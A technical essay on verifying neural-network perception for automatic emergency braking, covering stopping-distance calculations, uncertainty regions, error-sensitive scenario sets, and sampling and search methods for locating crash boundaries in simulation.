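# Verifying Learned Perception for Automatic Emergency Braking: Uncertainty Regions and the Grading of Boundary Cases

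## What emergency braking needs from perception, and what makes a case a boundary case

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a function that applies a car's brakes by itself when a collision is imminent. Under an Indian vehicle standard, *AIS 185* (2026), the system's job is to detect an imminent forward collision and activate the brakes to avoid it or make it less severe. *Intelligent Momentary Assisted Control for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2021) notes that "advanced", "automatic" and "autonomous" are interchangeable in practice, and some papers write AEBS for the system.

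A 2021 US law called for a rule requiring AEB in every new passenger vehicle. The car must warn the driver of an imminent crash and then brake if the driver doesn't. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, describes this background in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). NHTSA issued the rule in May 2024 and in November 2026 proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to 2031. Its announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, cites preliminary tests in which model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

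When automatic emergency braking performs poorly in low light, the cause is more likely to be perception than the brakes. The perception component is the learned part of the system, typically a neural network trained on labelled images. It turns sensor data into statements about the surroundings, such as "pedestrian, 18 m ahead". The rest of the system acts on these statements and is fairly ordinary engineering. The statements are hard to verify, mostly because it is hard to work out what the car does when one is slightly wrong.

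### The braking loop

An AEB system runs in a loop, many times a second. A sensor records the scene, the perception component interprets the recording, a braking rule turns the interpretation into a command, and the vehicle slows. The next recording then shows a scene that the last command has already changed. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, write the loop as four equations:

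$$x(t+1)=f(x(t),u(t)),\quad y(t)=g(x(t),w(t)),\quad z(t)=h(y(t)),\quad u(t)=c(z(t))$$

Here $x$ is the true state (distance to the obstacle, speed), $y$ is the sensor reading, which includes noise $w$, $z$ is the perception output, and $u$ is the braking command. In their model $z$ is a single bit, 1 for obstacle and 0 for no obstacle. When $z$ is 0, the car does not brake in that step, however close the obstacle is.

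Once the detector reports something, the rule needs a measure of urgency. Time to collision (TTC), which the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 347/2012* (2012) defines for legal purposes, is the distance to the object divided by the closing speed. The stopping distance is the road that the car covers before the brakes act, plus the road that it needs to shed its speed:

$$TTC=\frac{d}{v},\qquad d_{stop}=vT+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

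with $T$ the delay and $a$ the deceleration. For a stationary obstacle, dividing the stopping distance by $v$ gives the last TTC at which braking still prevents a collision, $T+v/2a$. This limit grows with speed, and a fixed TTC threshold does not. *Development and Simulation-based Testing of a 5G-Connected Intersection AEB System* (2021) describes TTC as the most widely used trigger and gives 2 seconds as the usual threshold. With a delay of 0.3 s and a deceleration of 8 m/s², the last moment for a car at 50 km/h comes at 1.17 s, so the 2-second trigger brakes about 0.8 s earlier than it has to. At 100 km/h the last moment comes at 2.04 s and the same trigger is slightly late. (The paper also describes a variant that raises the threshold as the road gets more slippery, which amounts to admitting $a$ into the rule.)

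Other rules use both quantities explicitly. Cleaveland and colleagues compute TTC and a warning index, which is the distance left after stopping divided by the distance the car covers in a driver's 2-second reaction time. The car brakes lightly if one of the two falls to its threshold, and fully if both do. *Implementing an Autonomous Emergency Braking with Simulink using two Radar Sensors* (2019) instead compares TTC with separate stopping times for the warning, two stages of partial braking, and full braking.

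At 50 km/h, every tenth of a second of delay adds 1.4 m to the stopping distance. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) cites figures of about 170 ms for sensing that braking is necessary and 200 ms for the braking action, so 0.3 s is slightly optimistic. There is also time for only a few perception estimates before the car must brake. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) shows that if a car at speed $v$ has a buffer of $r$ metres before it reaches its stopping distance, and perception delivers $f$ estimates a second, the guaranteed number of estimates in the buffer is $\lfloor rf/v\rfloor$. For a car at 50 km/h, a pedestrian who comes into range at 25 m and a detector that runs ten times a second, this gives six estimates.

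### What perception can get wrong

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) distinguishes existence uncertainty (whether there is an object), classification uncertainty (what it is) and state uncertainty (where it is and how fast it is moving). Its examples are an undetected road user, a pedestrian mistaken for a cyclist, and a road user whose speed the system underestimates.

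These do not all affect braking equally. Mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist may change nothing, because the car should brake for both. An error in distance or speed directly affects the results of the two formulas. An existence error can determine the whole outcome. It is either a false negative, where the detector misses a real object, or a false positive, where it reports an object that isn't there.

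False positives can be dangerous too, so a designer cannot make emergency braking safe by having the detector report everything. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*, a trade-press report, describes complaints of trucks braking for the shadow of an overpass or for a guardrail on a curve. NHTSA has been investigating certain Freightliner trucks since May 2023 after 18 complaints of braking without an obstacle. In some cases, the truck came to a complete stop in the travel lane.

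Computer-vision researchers mostly measure location accuracy with intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the predicted box and the true box overlap, divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1 and disjoint boxes score 0. IoU is a reasonable measure of how well a box is drawn, but it is a ratio of image areas, and the braking decision depends on distance in metres. Suppose a system infers distance from the height of the box, and the box is 10% too short but otherwise correct. The IoU is 0.9, which would count as excellent on most benchmarks. But a pedestrian at 16 m now appears to be at 17.8 m, and at 50 km/h the stopping limit lies between those two distances.

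Production cars detect pedestrians close to that limit. In *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems*, Hsu reports tests of eleven cars of model year 2020 that drove at 40 km/h towards a pedestrian mannequin, with the collision warning taken as the sign of detection. At night on low beam, three of the cars warned in only three of their six runs with a crossing mannequin. Averaged over the cars, the warning came at a TTC between 1.1 and 1.8 s by day, depending on the scenario, and between 0.7 and 1.3 s at night on low beam. With the delay and deceleration above, a car at 40 km/h has to brake by a TTC of about 1.0 s, and the average warning came later than that in both crossing scenarios at night. There were only a handful of runs per condition, and a warning is not a brake command. But the averages leave out every run without a warning,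 so they overstate the cars' performance.

### "Pedestrian" has no definition in pixels

Engineers verify ordinary software against a specification. The braking rule, for example, specifies the right command for each distance and speed, and a reviewer can check that the code produces it. ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, assumes that every component has a specification of this kind. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, argue that learned perception violates this assumption, and they ask what the specification for recognizing a pedestrian is.

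Dictionaries do not help much. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) tries Merriam-Webster's "a person going on foot", which, read literally, leaves out anyone in a wheelchair, and suggests that the specification might say "person" instead. Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, offer a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider. That is better, but is a child on a kick scooter a rider? Is someone with one foot off the kerb within the road? And suppose that a committee settled all of this. The definition would still be about people, while the detector's input is a grid of numbers, and nobody has a rule that separates the grids that show a person from those that do not. (If someone had one, there would be little reason to train a network.)

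*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) argues, I think correctly, that the labelled training images are not the specification, because a specification covers a potentially infinite set of inputs and a training set covers only the inputs that someone collected.

Passing a test on such images shows little about how the system performs on the rest. More testing does not solve this problem. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) argues that the data have too many dimensions for anyone to validate a system over all the conditions it is meant for.

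Partial specifications do exist. Salay and colleagues suggest that if a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet tall, engineers can use that limit to filter out false positives. Owner's manuals also contain partial specifications. In those that Hsu collected, several manufacturers limit detection to people between 1 and 2 m tall, and some warn that umbrellas, luggage or wheelchairs may prevent detection. Such rules remove some errors but do not resolve the central question.

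Engineers can specify that the vehicle must stop before it reaches the pedestrian. This requirement is about distance and time, so they can use a different kind of check and test whether the car stops in every situation that is possible given what the detector reported and how wrong such reports can be.

### Uncertainty regions and boundary cases

An uncertainty region is a set around a perception output that should contain the true value, either with certainty under stated assumptions or with a stated probability. It can be an interval of distances, an enlarged box or a range of detection probabilities. Czarnecki and Salay take the idea from metrology. Because the true value of a quantity is generally unknowable, engineers in that field have largely stopped talking about accuracy and instead estimate the spread of values they could reasonably attribute to the quantity. Some perception components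 output a probability distribution, but when a component outputs only a single number, engineers have to estimate the uncertainty from test results or other knowledge of the system.

A detector's confidence score cannot replace an uncertainty region. Henne, Gansloser and colleagues warn in *Enhancing the reliable perception of autonomous systems* that deep networks are overconfident and produce high scores in the wrong situations. Building a region that contains the truth takes separate methods and data.

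A boundary case is a case in which the right action or the safety verdict changes somewhere inside the region, or in which the correct label itself is in dispute. For a distance interval $[d_{lo},d_{hi}]$ and a known speed, the safety verdict changes exactly when

$$d_{lo}<d_{stop}\le d_{hi}$$

This is the boundary case at the physical limit of stopping, where the car stops in time at one end of the interval but not at the other.

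Boundary cases also arise at the detector's thresholds, where the system switches between braking and not braking. Under the rule in *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026), the car brakes only if a score from the camera image reaches a threshold $\tau$, the range is between 3 and 25 m, and TTC minus 1 second is below 2.5 s. If a pedestrian's score falls just under $\tau$, the car doesn't brake, though a slightly brighter jacket might have raised the score enough. How much a boundary case matters depends on the distance left to stop. At 50 km/h, an object with a distance region of 23 to 28 m straddles the 25 m limit, but even at 23 m the car has almost 7 m to spare, and the next few frames will probably make clear whether it should brake. If the score hovers around $\tau$ when the pedestrian is 17 m away, the car has no time to wait for more frames.

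Disputed labels are a different problem, because better sensors do not resolve them. Czarnecki and Salay use the term conceptual uncertainty for cases where a definition allows several readings, so that careful labellers disagree about the same image. The rate of disagreement is one way to measure this uncertainty. If half of the labellers call a person on a kick scooter a pedestrian and the detector reports no pedestrian, its output is a false negative under their labels but correct under the other half's.

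### A pedestrian at 18 m

Take a car at 50 km/h (13.89 m/s), with a delay of 0.3 s and a deceleration of 8 m/s², and a pedestrian who stands still in its lane. The car needs

$$d_{stop}=13.89\times0.3+\frac{13.89^2}{2\times8}=4.17+12.06\approx16.2\ \text{m}$$

The detector reports 18 m. Taken alone, this number gives a reassuring answer: if the system commands full braking now, the car stops 1.8 m short. Suppose, however, that errors of up to 3 m are realistic at this range, so that the region runs from 15 to 21 m. The outcome then depends on where in the region the pedestrian really stands:

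| True distance | Outcome if the system commands full braking now |
|---|---|
| 15 m | hits the pedestrian at about 16 km/h |
| 16 m | hits at about 7 km/h |
| 18 m | stops 1.8 m short |
| 21 m | stops 4.8 m short |
| 24 m | stops 7.8 m short |

The point estimate of 18 m gives no sign that this is a boundary case. At a true distance of 15 m, the car is 1.2 m short of the road it needs to stop. Even a small shortfall matters, because a shortfall of $\delta$ metres leaves an impact speed of $\sqrt{2a\delta}$, which rises steeply near $\delta = 0$. Being just 10 cm short means a collision at about 4.6 km/h. At 15 m, braking still removes about 90% of the car's kinetic energy, which a verdict of "collision" alone would not show.

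Now suppose the detector reports 21 m, with a region of 18 to 24 m. The car can stop in time for every distance in the region, so this is not a boundary case. If the system waits, it becomes one after about 0.13 s, when the lower end of the region reaches 16.2 m. That is little more than one frame for a detector that runs ten times a second. A cautious rule could brake on the lower end of the region instead of the estimate, but it would then brake 3 m earlier every time, including when nobody is there.

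The classification depends on the region as well as the scene. With errors of at most 1 m, the same report of 18 m would give a region of 17 to 19 m and no boundary case. A region of 10 to 15 m would not give one either, because the car would hit the pedestrian at every distance in it. The stopping limit also depends on the road. If the road allows a deceleration of only 6 m/s², the car needs 20.2 m to stop, and the report of 21 m, with its region of 18 to 24 m, becomes a boundary case even though the detector's report is the same.

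## Finding the situations in which a perception error decides the outcome

The pedestrian at 18 m was one situation at one speed, but emergency braking has to work over a wide range of speeds and distances. In many of these situations a perception error makes no difference, because the obstacle is either far enough away for a later frame to correct the error or too close for any braking to help. The situations worth testing lie in between. They form the error-sensitive set, which contains the driving situations that are safe if perception works and unsafe if it fails.

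Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) showed how to compute the set of situations in which a perception error decides the outcome, using AEB as their example, in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*. They call this set the "region of uncertainty", an unfortunate name here because it is a set of driving situations, not a region around any perception output.

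### Two analyses and a subtraction

Falsification means searching for a failure. Given a simulation model of the vehicle and a formal safety requirement, the engineer looks for a starting state and a sequence of inputs that make the model violate the requirement. With a camera in the loop, the inputs include every image that the camera could deliver. For colour images of 1000 × 600 pixels there are $256^{1{,}800{,}000}$ of these, a number with more than four million digits. The algorithm therefore keeps images out of the problem for as long as it can:

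1. Replace the classifier with a perfect one, so that only inputs such as starting speed and distance remain. A falsifier (a program that searches simulations for violations) divides these situations into a safe set $S^+$ and an unsafe remainder.
2. Replace the classifier with one that is wrong on every image, and repeat the analysis. Call the safe situations $S^-$.
3. Subtract. The error-sensitive set is $E=S^+\setminus S^-$.
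4. Search for images that show a situation in $E$ and that the real classifier gets wrong.
5. Run the full model, with the real classifier, on each of these. A collision is a counterexample for the complete system.
6. If there is no collision, revise the set and go back to step 4, until a collision turns up or the computing budget runs out.

The algorithm also returns the situations that were already unsafe in step 1. No classifier can make those situations safe, so they are a problem for the designer of the braking rule.

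For example, suppose a car has the 0.3 s delay and 8 m/s² deceleration from the last section, and relies on a camera for obstacles beyond 30 m and a faultless radar for everything nearer. If the camera misses everything, the car detects an obstacle only at 30 m, which is early enough to stop at any speed up to about 71 km/h. Below that speed the error-sensitive set is empty, because the car avoids a collision even without the camera. At 100 km/h the car needs 56.6 m to stop. A stationary vehicle 60 m ahead is then in the set, because the car stops 3.4 m short of it if the camera works but hits it at about 74 km/h if the camera fails. A stationary vehicle at 50 m is not in the set, because the car hits it either way.

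A recent comparison used a real perception module in place of the always-wrong one. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) reports 54 scenarios in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. With the simulator's ground truth instead of perception, the car finished all 54 safely. With the learned module it finished 9, and in the other 45 it hit the vehicle in front or left its lane. Those 45 are confirmed failures of one module, whereas the members of $E$ are only candidates. (They say little about how often such failures occur in ordinary traffic.)

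The upper limit of the comparison can also be what is physically possible. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches for scenarios in which braking or steering could still prevent a collision but the driving software fails to avoid it. It varies the behaviour of other vehicles but not perception errors, so a crash in its tests could come from either the planner or the detector. When the upper limit is a perfect classifier, both analyses use the same controller, so only perception can account for the difference between them.

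### Searching the images

Step 4 still requires a search over the space of all images. Dreossi and colleagues shrink that space by choosing a few meaningful ways to vary a picture. They start from a car on a desert highway and vary its lateral position, its distance and the brightness of the scene, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A scene generator turns any three such values into a picture, so the search only has to cover a three-dimensional cube.

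Random points in a cube clump together and leave holes, and a hole may hide a cluster of errors. A better sampling method keeps the discrepancy low, which for $m$ points $X$ is

$$D(X)=\sup_{B}\left|\frac{\#(X,B)}{m}-vol(B)\right|$$

where $B$ ranges over boxes inside the cube and $\#(X,B)$ counts the points in $B$. If the discrepancy is low, every box holds roughly its fair share of points. The Halton sequence achieves this by writing the index of each sample in a prime base and reversing the digits behind the point. In base 2 this gives 0.5, 0.25, 0.75, 0.125 and so on, always dropping the next value into a gap. Each further dimension uses another prime. A lattice sequence instead takes sample $i$ of $m$ to be $(i/m,\{i\alpha_1\},\{i\alpha_2\})$, where the $\alpha$ are irrational and the braces keep only the fractional part.

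The analyser runs the network on each sampled picture and interpolates between the results to build a map of where the network fails, which takes little computation. It then compares the map with the network on fresh samples, adding more points until the two disagree on less than a chosen share of those samples. This loop is not guaranteed to end, but Dreossi and colleagues report that it always did in practice.

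They applied this to AlexNet and Inception-v3, two image classifiers from the 2010s. With 1,000 lattice points and 300 random test pictures, the map's predictions differed from AlexNet's outputs on 8.67% of the pictures and from Inception-v3's on 17.33%. These percentages measure the interpolation's error, not the networks' error rates, and Inception-v3 recognized more of the cars than AlexNet did. AlexNet did well when the car was in one of the two lanes but often missed it in the middle of the road, perhaps because its training data contained few such pictures. For Inception-v3, the sampling found an isolated miss within a cluster of correct answers.

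Brightness is still worth varying, but testing only one kind of brightness change could mislead an engineer. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a closed-loop search over camera and LiDAR faults in the driving system Apollo. Overexposing the camera led to 28.1 safety violations on average, compared with 9.6 for the plain brightening used in a standard corruption benchmark and 0.5 for changes in lens brightness.

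### The braking study

The main experiment of Dreossi and colleagues uses a Simulink model of a car that approaches a stationary vehicle at a starting speed of 0 to 40 mph from a distance of 0 to 60 m. Radars measure the distance up to 30 m. Beyond that, the camera and its classifier alert the system, which goes into a warning mode. The requirement is

$$G(\neg(dist(t)\le 0))$$

where $G$ means "at all times": the distance must never reach zero. A formula of this kind also has a numerical value, its robustness. Here the robustness is simply the smallest distance during the run. A positive value means that the car stopped short. A negative one means that the simulated car drove on through the obstacle by that many metres.

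Since the system relies on the classifier only beyond 30 m, the error-sensitive set lies entirely above that line. From it they picked candidates such as 25 mph at 40 m. The distance fixes one coordinate of the picture, and the map of AlexNet's errors supplied the other two: a car near the middle of the road in a dim scene. They then ran the full model on several candidates:

| Starting speed | Starting distance | Smallest distance in the run | Outcome |
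|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | −24.60 m | collision |
| 27 mph | 45 m | −23.86 m | collision |
| 31 mph | 56 m | −24.38 m | collision |
| 24 mph | 35 m | 7.40 m | stops |
| 25 mph | 45 m | 7.67 m | stops |
| 28 mph | 50 m | 9.93 m | stops |

The runs in which the car stopped are benign misclassifications. Membership in the set means that a permanently wrong classifier causes a collision, and a single misclassified image is a much smaller error.

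In the run at 27 mph, they then moved the obstacle from the middle of the road to the side, where AlexNet recognized it. With speed and distance unchanged, the smallest distance rose from −23.86 m to 9.09 m. The same change at 31 mph raised it from −24.38 m to 12.41 m. In these two cases the classifier clearly decided the outcome.

The isolated miss by Inception-v3 had no effect on the outcome. It corresponds to a distance of 4.88 m, where braking relies on the radar, so the car collided from the same starting speeds as with a perfect classifier. A test of the network alone would have counted this miss like any other error, which might have led to unnecessary retraining.

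Two features of the study limit how far its results apply to real cars. First, at 40 mph, a car with the delay and deceleration used above stops in about 25 m, so a radar with a range of 30 m would have prevented all of these collisions. Since the Simulink model did produce them, its brakes must act later or more weakly, or its car must speed up first. The error-sensitive set therefore depends on the controller as much as on the classifier, and a better braking rule could have emptied it. Second, most of the sampling effort went into pictures that the braking study did not need. The pairs of distances and picture coordinates imply that the cube is 200 m deep, so only about 150 of the 1,000 lattice points can have fallen between 30 and 60 m.

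In a second experiment, the researchers skipped the two analyses and searched directly for images that cause a crash. The obstacle was a cow. They trained the network on 800 images from a driving simulator, and it was 95% accurate on 200 others. They then varied the cow's rotation, its lateral position by up to 4 m, and the strength of the red channel. Both Halton sampling and a regular grid found a cluster of images in which the network missed the cow. Most of the misses that the researchers then ran in the simulator led to a collision.

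### When the search finds nothing

Every collision found in step 5 is real, at least within the model, because the full loop ran with the actual classifier. Finding no collisions does not show that none can occur. Dreossi and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot expect to prove systems of this kind correct.

A thousand points in a cube is about ten along each edge, so the search can miss a region of errors narrower than a tenth of the range. If the picture varies in six ways instead of three, a thousand points is only about three along each edge. The search also covers only the variations that somebody thought of, so a search over desert pictures never tests rain, a pram or a different road. The boundaries of $S^+$ and $S^-$ also come from sampled simulations, so a situation close to a boundary may be on the wrong side.

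Dreossi and colleagues suggest that the same decomposition would yield a guarantee if a verifier could prove the simplified models safe and a systematic refinement covered the whole error-sensitive set. They leave this to future work, and it requires bounds on what the classifier can do, which sampling does not provide.

### Is "always wrong" the worst case?

The subtraction in step 3 discards every situation that is safe with an always-wrong classifier. Discarding them is justified only if no other pattern of errors does more harm than always being wrong.

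For a simple braking rule, where a miss means only that the car does not brake in that frame, a miss in every frame is the worst case. A car that brakes in some frames is never faster at any point on the road than a car that never brakes, and adding a detection never makes the outcome worse.

The argument fails when the controller has memory. Consider a hypothetical but plausible rule for a system with a camera and a radar: brake once the camera has confirmed a radar object continuously for 0.3 s, or once the radar has reported the object for 0.8 s without any camera confirmation. The second condition covers a blind camera. Suppose the radar first reports a pedestrian 30 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. With a perfect camera, the car brakes at 25.8 m, in ample time. With a camera that misses everything, it brakes at 18.9 m and still stops 2.7 m short of the pedestrian. Now suppose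 the camera runs ten times a second and detects the pedestrian in one frame out of four. Confirmation never lasts 0.3 s, and each isolated detection resets the 0.8 s timer, so the car never brakes and hits the pedestrian at full speed. This situation is missing from the error-sensitive set because the car stops in time both with the perfect camera and with the one that misses everything.

Distance errors raise a similar problem, because "always wrong" has no clear meaning for a number. If the system estimates closing speed from successive distances, a constant error of 3 m leaves the speed correct. But if the error grows by 1 m between two frames 0.1 s apart, the estimated speed drops by 10 m/s. For a car closing at 50 km/h with a reported distance of 18 m, the time to collision then appears to be 4.6 s instead of 1.3 s.

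One remedy is to skip the always-wrong analysis and treat all of $S^+$ as the candidate set, a simplification that Dreossi and colleagues allow. The image search then has to cover a larger set, but that set no longer depends on any assumption about the worst pattern. Another remedy is to test the patterns. The example has about ten frames between first sight and the last moment to brake, which gives $2^{10}=1{,}024$ sequences of hits and misses, and a simulation without images can run all of them. For more complex errors, *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) offers a framework that inserts six types of false perception between the perception component and the controller, so an engineer can test a controller against them without finding images that cause them.

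### Fitting the boundary between crash and no crash

Tests are most informative near the edge of the set, where a small change in speed or distance reverses the outcome. Each point requires a simulation, so the aim is to locate the edge with few simulations.

Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, do this with Gaussian process classification. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which nearby inputs tend to have similar values. The classifier assumes a hidden function $f$ of this kind and squeezes it through a logistic curve $\sigma$ to get a probability between 0 and 1:

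$$p(\text{collision}\mid x)=\int \sigma(f)\,p(f\mid x,\text{runs so far})\,df$$

The boundary is where this probability equals one half. Where there are few runs, the probability changes slowly across the boundary, so the fit also shows how uncertain its location still is.

Their test system is a car with a radar that approaches the end of a traffic jam in a left-hand bend with a 50 m radius. Three parameters vary: the car's speed (40 to 70 km/h), the speed of the last vehicle in the jam (5 to 20 km/h) and the opening angle of the radar (10 to 25°). They fitted the boundary to 100 runs and to 1,000 runs, each time holding back a tenth for testing. They also compared purely random sampling with Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each parameter's range into intervals and covers them evenly.

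The largest distance between the boundaries from random and Latin hypercube sampling fell from 4.5 with 100 runs to 1.25 with 1,000. These distances have no single unit because they seem to combine km/h with degrees. Latin hypercube sampling did slightly better with few runs. Its boundary from 100 runs was at most 3.75 away from its boundary from 1,000, compared with 4.75 for random sampling.

All the runs are fixed in advance, so there is no real search rule here. The obvious improvement is to place the next run where the collision probability is closest to one half, and Batsch and colleagues name adaptive sampling near the boundary as future work. They also neglect radar errors, so they map the edge of $S^+$. To find the error-sensitive set, an engineer has to fit a second boundary with the sensor failing. The computation grows with the cube of the number of runs, which is negligible for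 100 runs and a nuisance for 10,000.

### How much perception error is tolerable

The edge can also run through the space of perception errors instead of driving situations. A team that develops a detector would like to know which miss rates and distance errors the vehicle can cope with, since that gives it a target before the detector exists. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, treat this as level-set estimation. They describe the perception component by a few performance figures $\eta$, such as detection probability and field of view, and look for the set

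$$I=\{\eta\mid P_{fail}(\eta)<\gamma\}$$

where $P_{fail}$ is the probability that a simulated episode ends in failure and $\gamma$ is the highest acceptable value.

The brute-force method puts a grid over the performance figures and runs thousands of episodes at every point. Katz and colleagues compare three ways to use fewer episodes. A Gaussian process can model $P_{fail}$ directly, with an estimate $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$ at each point. A point counts as safe once $\mu+\beta\sigma\le\gamma$, where $\beta$ sets the confidence, and the next batch of episodes is run where it should enlarge the safe set most. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) describes a two-sided version of this rule, in which a confidence interval can place a point above or below the threshold, and the points it leaves undecided guide further sampling.

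The threshold bandit, named after the slot machine, treats each grid point as a machine with an unknown failure rate and each episode as one pull. After $p$ successes and $q$ failures, the success rate has the distribution $Beta(1+p,1+q)$. The next episode goes to the point that maximizes

$$P(P_{fail}<\gamma)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/c)}{2N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of episodes so far at that point and $c$ controls how strongly the rule favours neglected points. Points that have already qualified as safe drop out. The weakness is that each point learns only from its own episodes. Katz and colleagues therefore propose smoothing bandits, in which an episode also counts at neighbouring points, with a weight that falls with distance. The method estimates from the data how far this sharing should extend, and it shares less where the failure rate changes quickly.

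They tested all three methods on a pendulum that a controller keeps upright from camera images. The performance figures were the spread of the errors in angle and in angular velocity, and $\gamma$ was 0.1. Running 10,000 episodes at every point of a 21 × 21 grid took 4.41 million episodes. The Gaussian process and the plain bandit each found most of the safe set with 5,000 episodes, and the smoothing bandit did so with 500. After 2,000 episodes, the smoothing bandit's safe set wrongly included two points, which is within the 5% that the chosen confidence allows. The smoothing bandit also needed the fewest simulated encounters on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, where there were three performance figures and the full grid took about 35 million encounters.

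None of these tests involve driving, and their thresholds are very lenient ($\gamma$ was 0.3 for the aircraft). AEB would need stricter thresholds, which require more episodes. Under the beta distribution above, a point with no failures needs 28 episodes to qualify at $\gamma=0.1$ with 95% confidence, and about 3,000 at $\gamma=0.001$. Sharing information between neighbouring points reduces this requirement but cannot remove it.

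The other difference is that a detector's misses come in runs of consecutive frames, whereas the two errors in the pendulum test are independent of each other. Suppose the car from the last section, which gets six estimates before it must brake, needs only one detection to trigger the brakes. With a miss rate of 20%, the probability that the detector misses a pedestrian all six times is 0.000064 if misses are independent from frame to frame, but 0.2 if it either sees a given pedestrian throughout or not at all. A requirement on the miss rate is therefore of little use unless it also specifies how misses cluster.

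### Searching situations and errors together

Grids and fitted surfaces become impractical with more parameters. In *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*, Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023) search for combinations of a driving scenario and a sequence of perception outputs that lie close to the line between safe and unsafe. Their method, MLCSHE, manipulates the outputs directly rather than testing a particular detector, so the results remain valid after the detector has been retrained.

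An evolutionary search scores a population of candidates and breeds the next generation from the best. MLCSHE keeps two populations, one of scenarios and one of output sequences. A candidate from either population cannot be scored alone, because only a pair can cause a collision. MLCSHE therefore runs each candidate with several partners from the other population and gives it the score of its best pair. It draws the partners for the next generation from a small archive of good and deliberately dissimilar candidates.

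The score is the search rule. Simulations contain random elements, such as pedestrians who wander about, so Sharifi and colleagues define the boundary by a proportion: it runs where a share $p_{th}$ of the neighbouring pairs is unsafe. For each pair they count the unsafe runs among its simulated neighbours, compute a confidence interval $[L,U]$ for the true share, and take

$$fitness=\frac{\max(|U-p_{th}|,\,|L-p_{th}|)}{\max(p_{th},\,1-p_{th})}$$

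Lower scores are better. With $p_{th}=0.05$, an interval from 0.05 to 0.15 scores 0.105 and one from 0.4 to 0.6 scores 0.579. A pair with few simulated neighbours has a wide interval, so it scores badly even if it lies on the boundary.

The system under test was Pylot, an open-source driving system, running in the CARLA simulator. A run counted as unsafe if the car came within 1.5 m of the vehicle in front. The search space had 29 dimensions, with seven parameters for the scenario and eleven for each of up to two detected objects. Each search had a budget of 1,300 simulations of about five minutes each, or two and a half days with two running in parallel. With $p_{th}=0.1$, pairs were counted if they scored below 0.1 and differed from each other by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Over ten repetitions, MLCSHE found 167 such pairs on average, an ordinary genetic algorithm found 67, and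 random search found one in every two repetitions.

MLCSHE outlines the boundary broadly but rather imprecisely, and its advantage disappears if the pairs have to be very close to the boundary. For a score below 0.03, the genetic algorithm found 12 pairs and MLCSHE found none. No method found any pairs below 0.01, because the formula would then require the whole interval to lie within 0.009 of $p_{th}$. That would take more than 4,000 simulated neighbours of a single pair, over three times the entire budget.

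Each detected object has its own start and end time, so the search includes temporary errors and does not assume that being wrong the whole time is the worst case. But it allows at most two detected objects, and each appears and disappears only once, so the search cannot represent a camera that detects the pedestrian in one frame out of four.

### Choosing a method

Gaussian process classification is the sensible method to start with when there are two or three parameters and each simulation takes minutes. At five minutes a run, 100 runs take about eight hours on one machine and 1,000 take three and a half days.

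If the remaining distance in a simulation varies smoothly, fitting it directly extracts more from each run than recording only whether the car crashed. An engineer can also choose a whole batch of runs in advance and simulate them on several machines at once because, as *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* notes, the uncertainty of such a fit depends on where the runs are and not on their results. But the fit assumes a continuous response. In the study with AlexNet, moving the obstacle sideways made the smallest distance jump by more than 30 m, and a smooth surface fitted through such a jump puts the boundary in the wrong place. Classifying runs by whether the car crashed is safer wherever a missed detection can switch the braking off.

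Smoothing bandits suit a team that wants a target for its detector, provided that there are only two or three performance figures. Five figures with 21 values each would give about four million grid points. The method also needs episodes that run quickly, because a strict $\gamma$ requires thousands of them. These episodes don't need images. According to earlier AEB work cited in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025), photorealistic simulation may be unnecessary if the simulated errors have the right characteristics and distribution. Such a simulation needs only the equations of motion and a random number generator, and can run in a fraction of a second. The search for misclassified pictures still requires images.

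Co-evolutionary search is the only one of these methods with results for dozens of parameters, and an outline will probably take days of computing. A team can often use fewer parameters. For AEB, the two analyses with a perfect and a failing classifier need only speed, distance and perhaps road friction, and they run without images. An engineer can map $S^+$ and $S^-$ this way in an afternoon, check the hit-and-miss patterns near the edge, and run the five-minute simulations only for the situations that remain.

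## Putting an uncertainty region around each perception output

The pedestrian at 18 m had a region of 15 to 21 m because errors of up to 3 m seemed realistic. For a real detector, an engineer has to justify the error limit. They can derive the largest error that a minimum box overlap permits, estimate a margin from the errors on held-out data, or bound the detector's error rate separately for each set of driving conditions.

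### Enlarging the box for the worst case

In *Unaligned but Safe*, Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022) assume that the IoU of the predicted and true boxes never falls below some value $\rho$. They ask by what factor $k$ the predicted box must be enlarged about its centre to always contain the true box.

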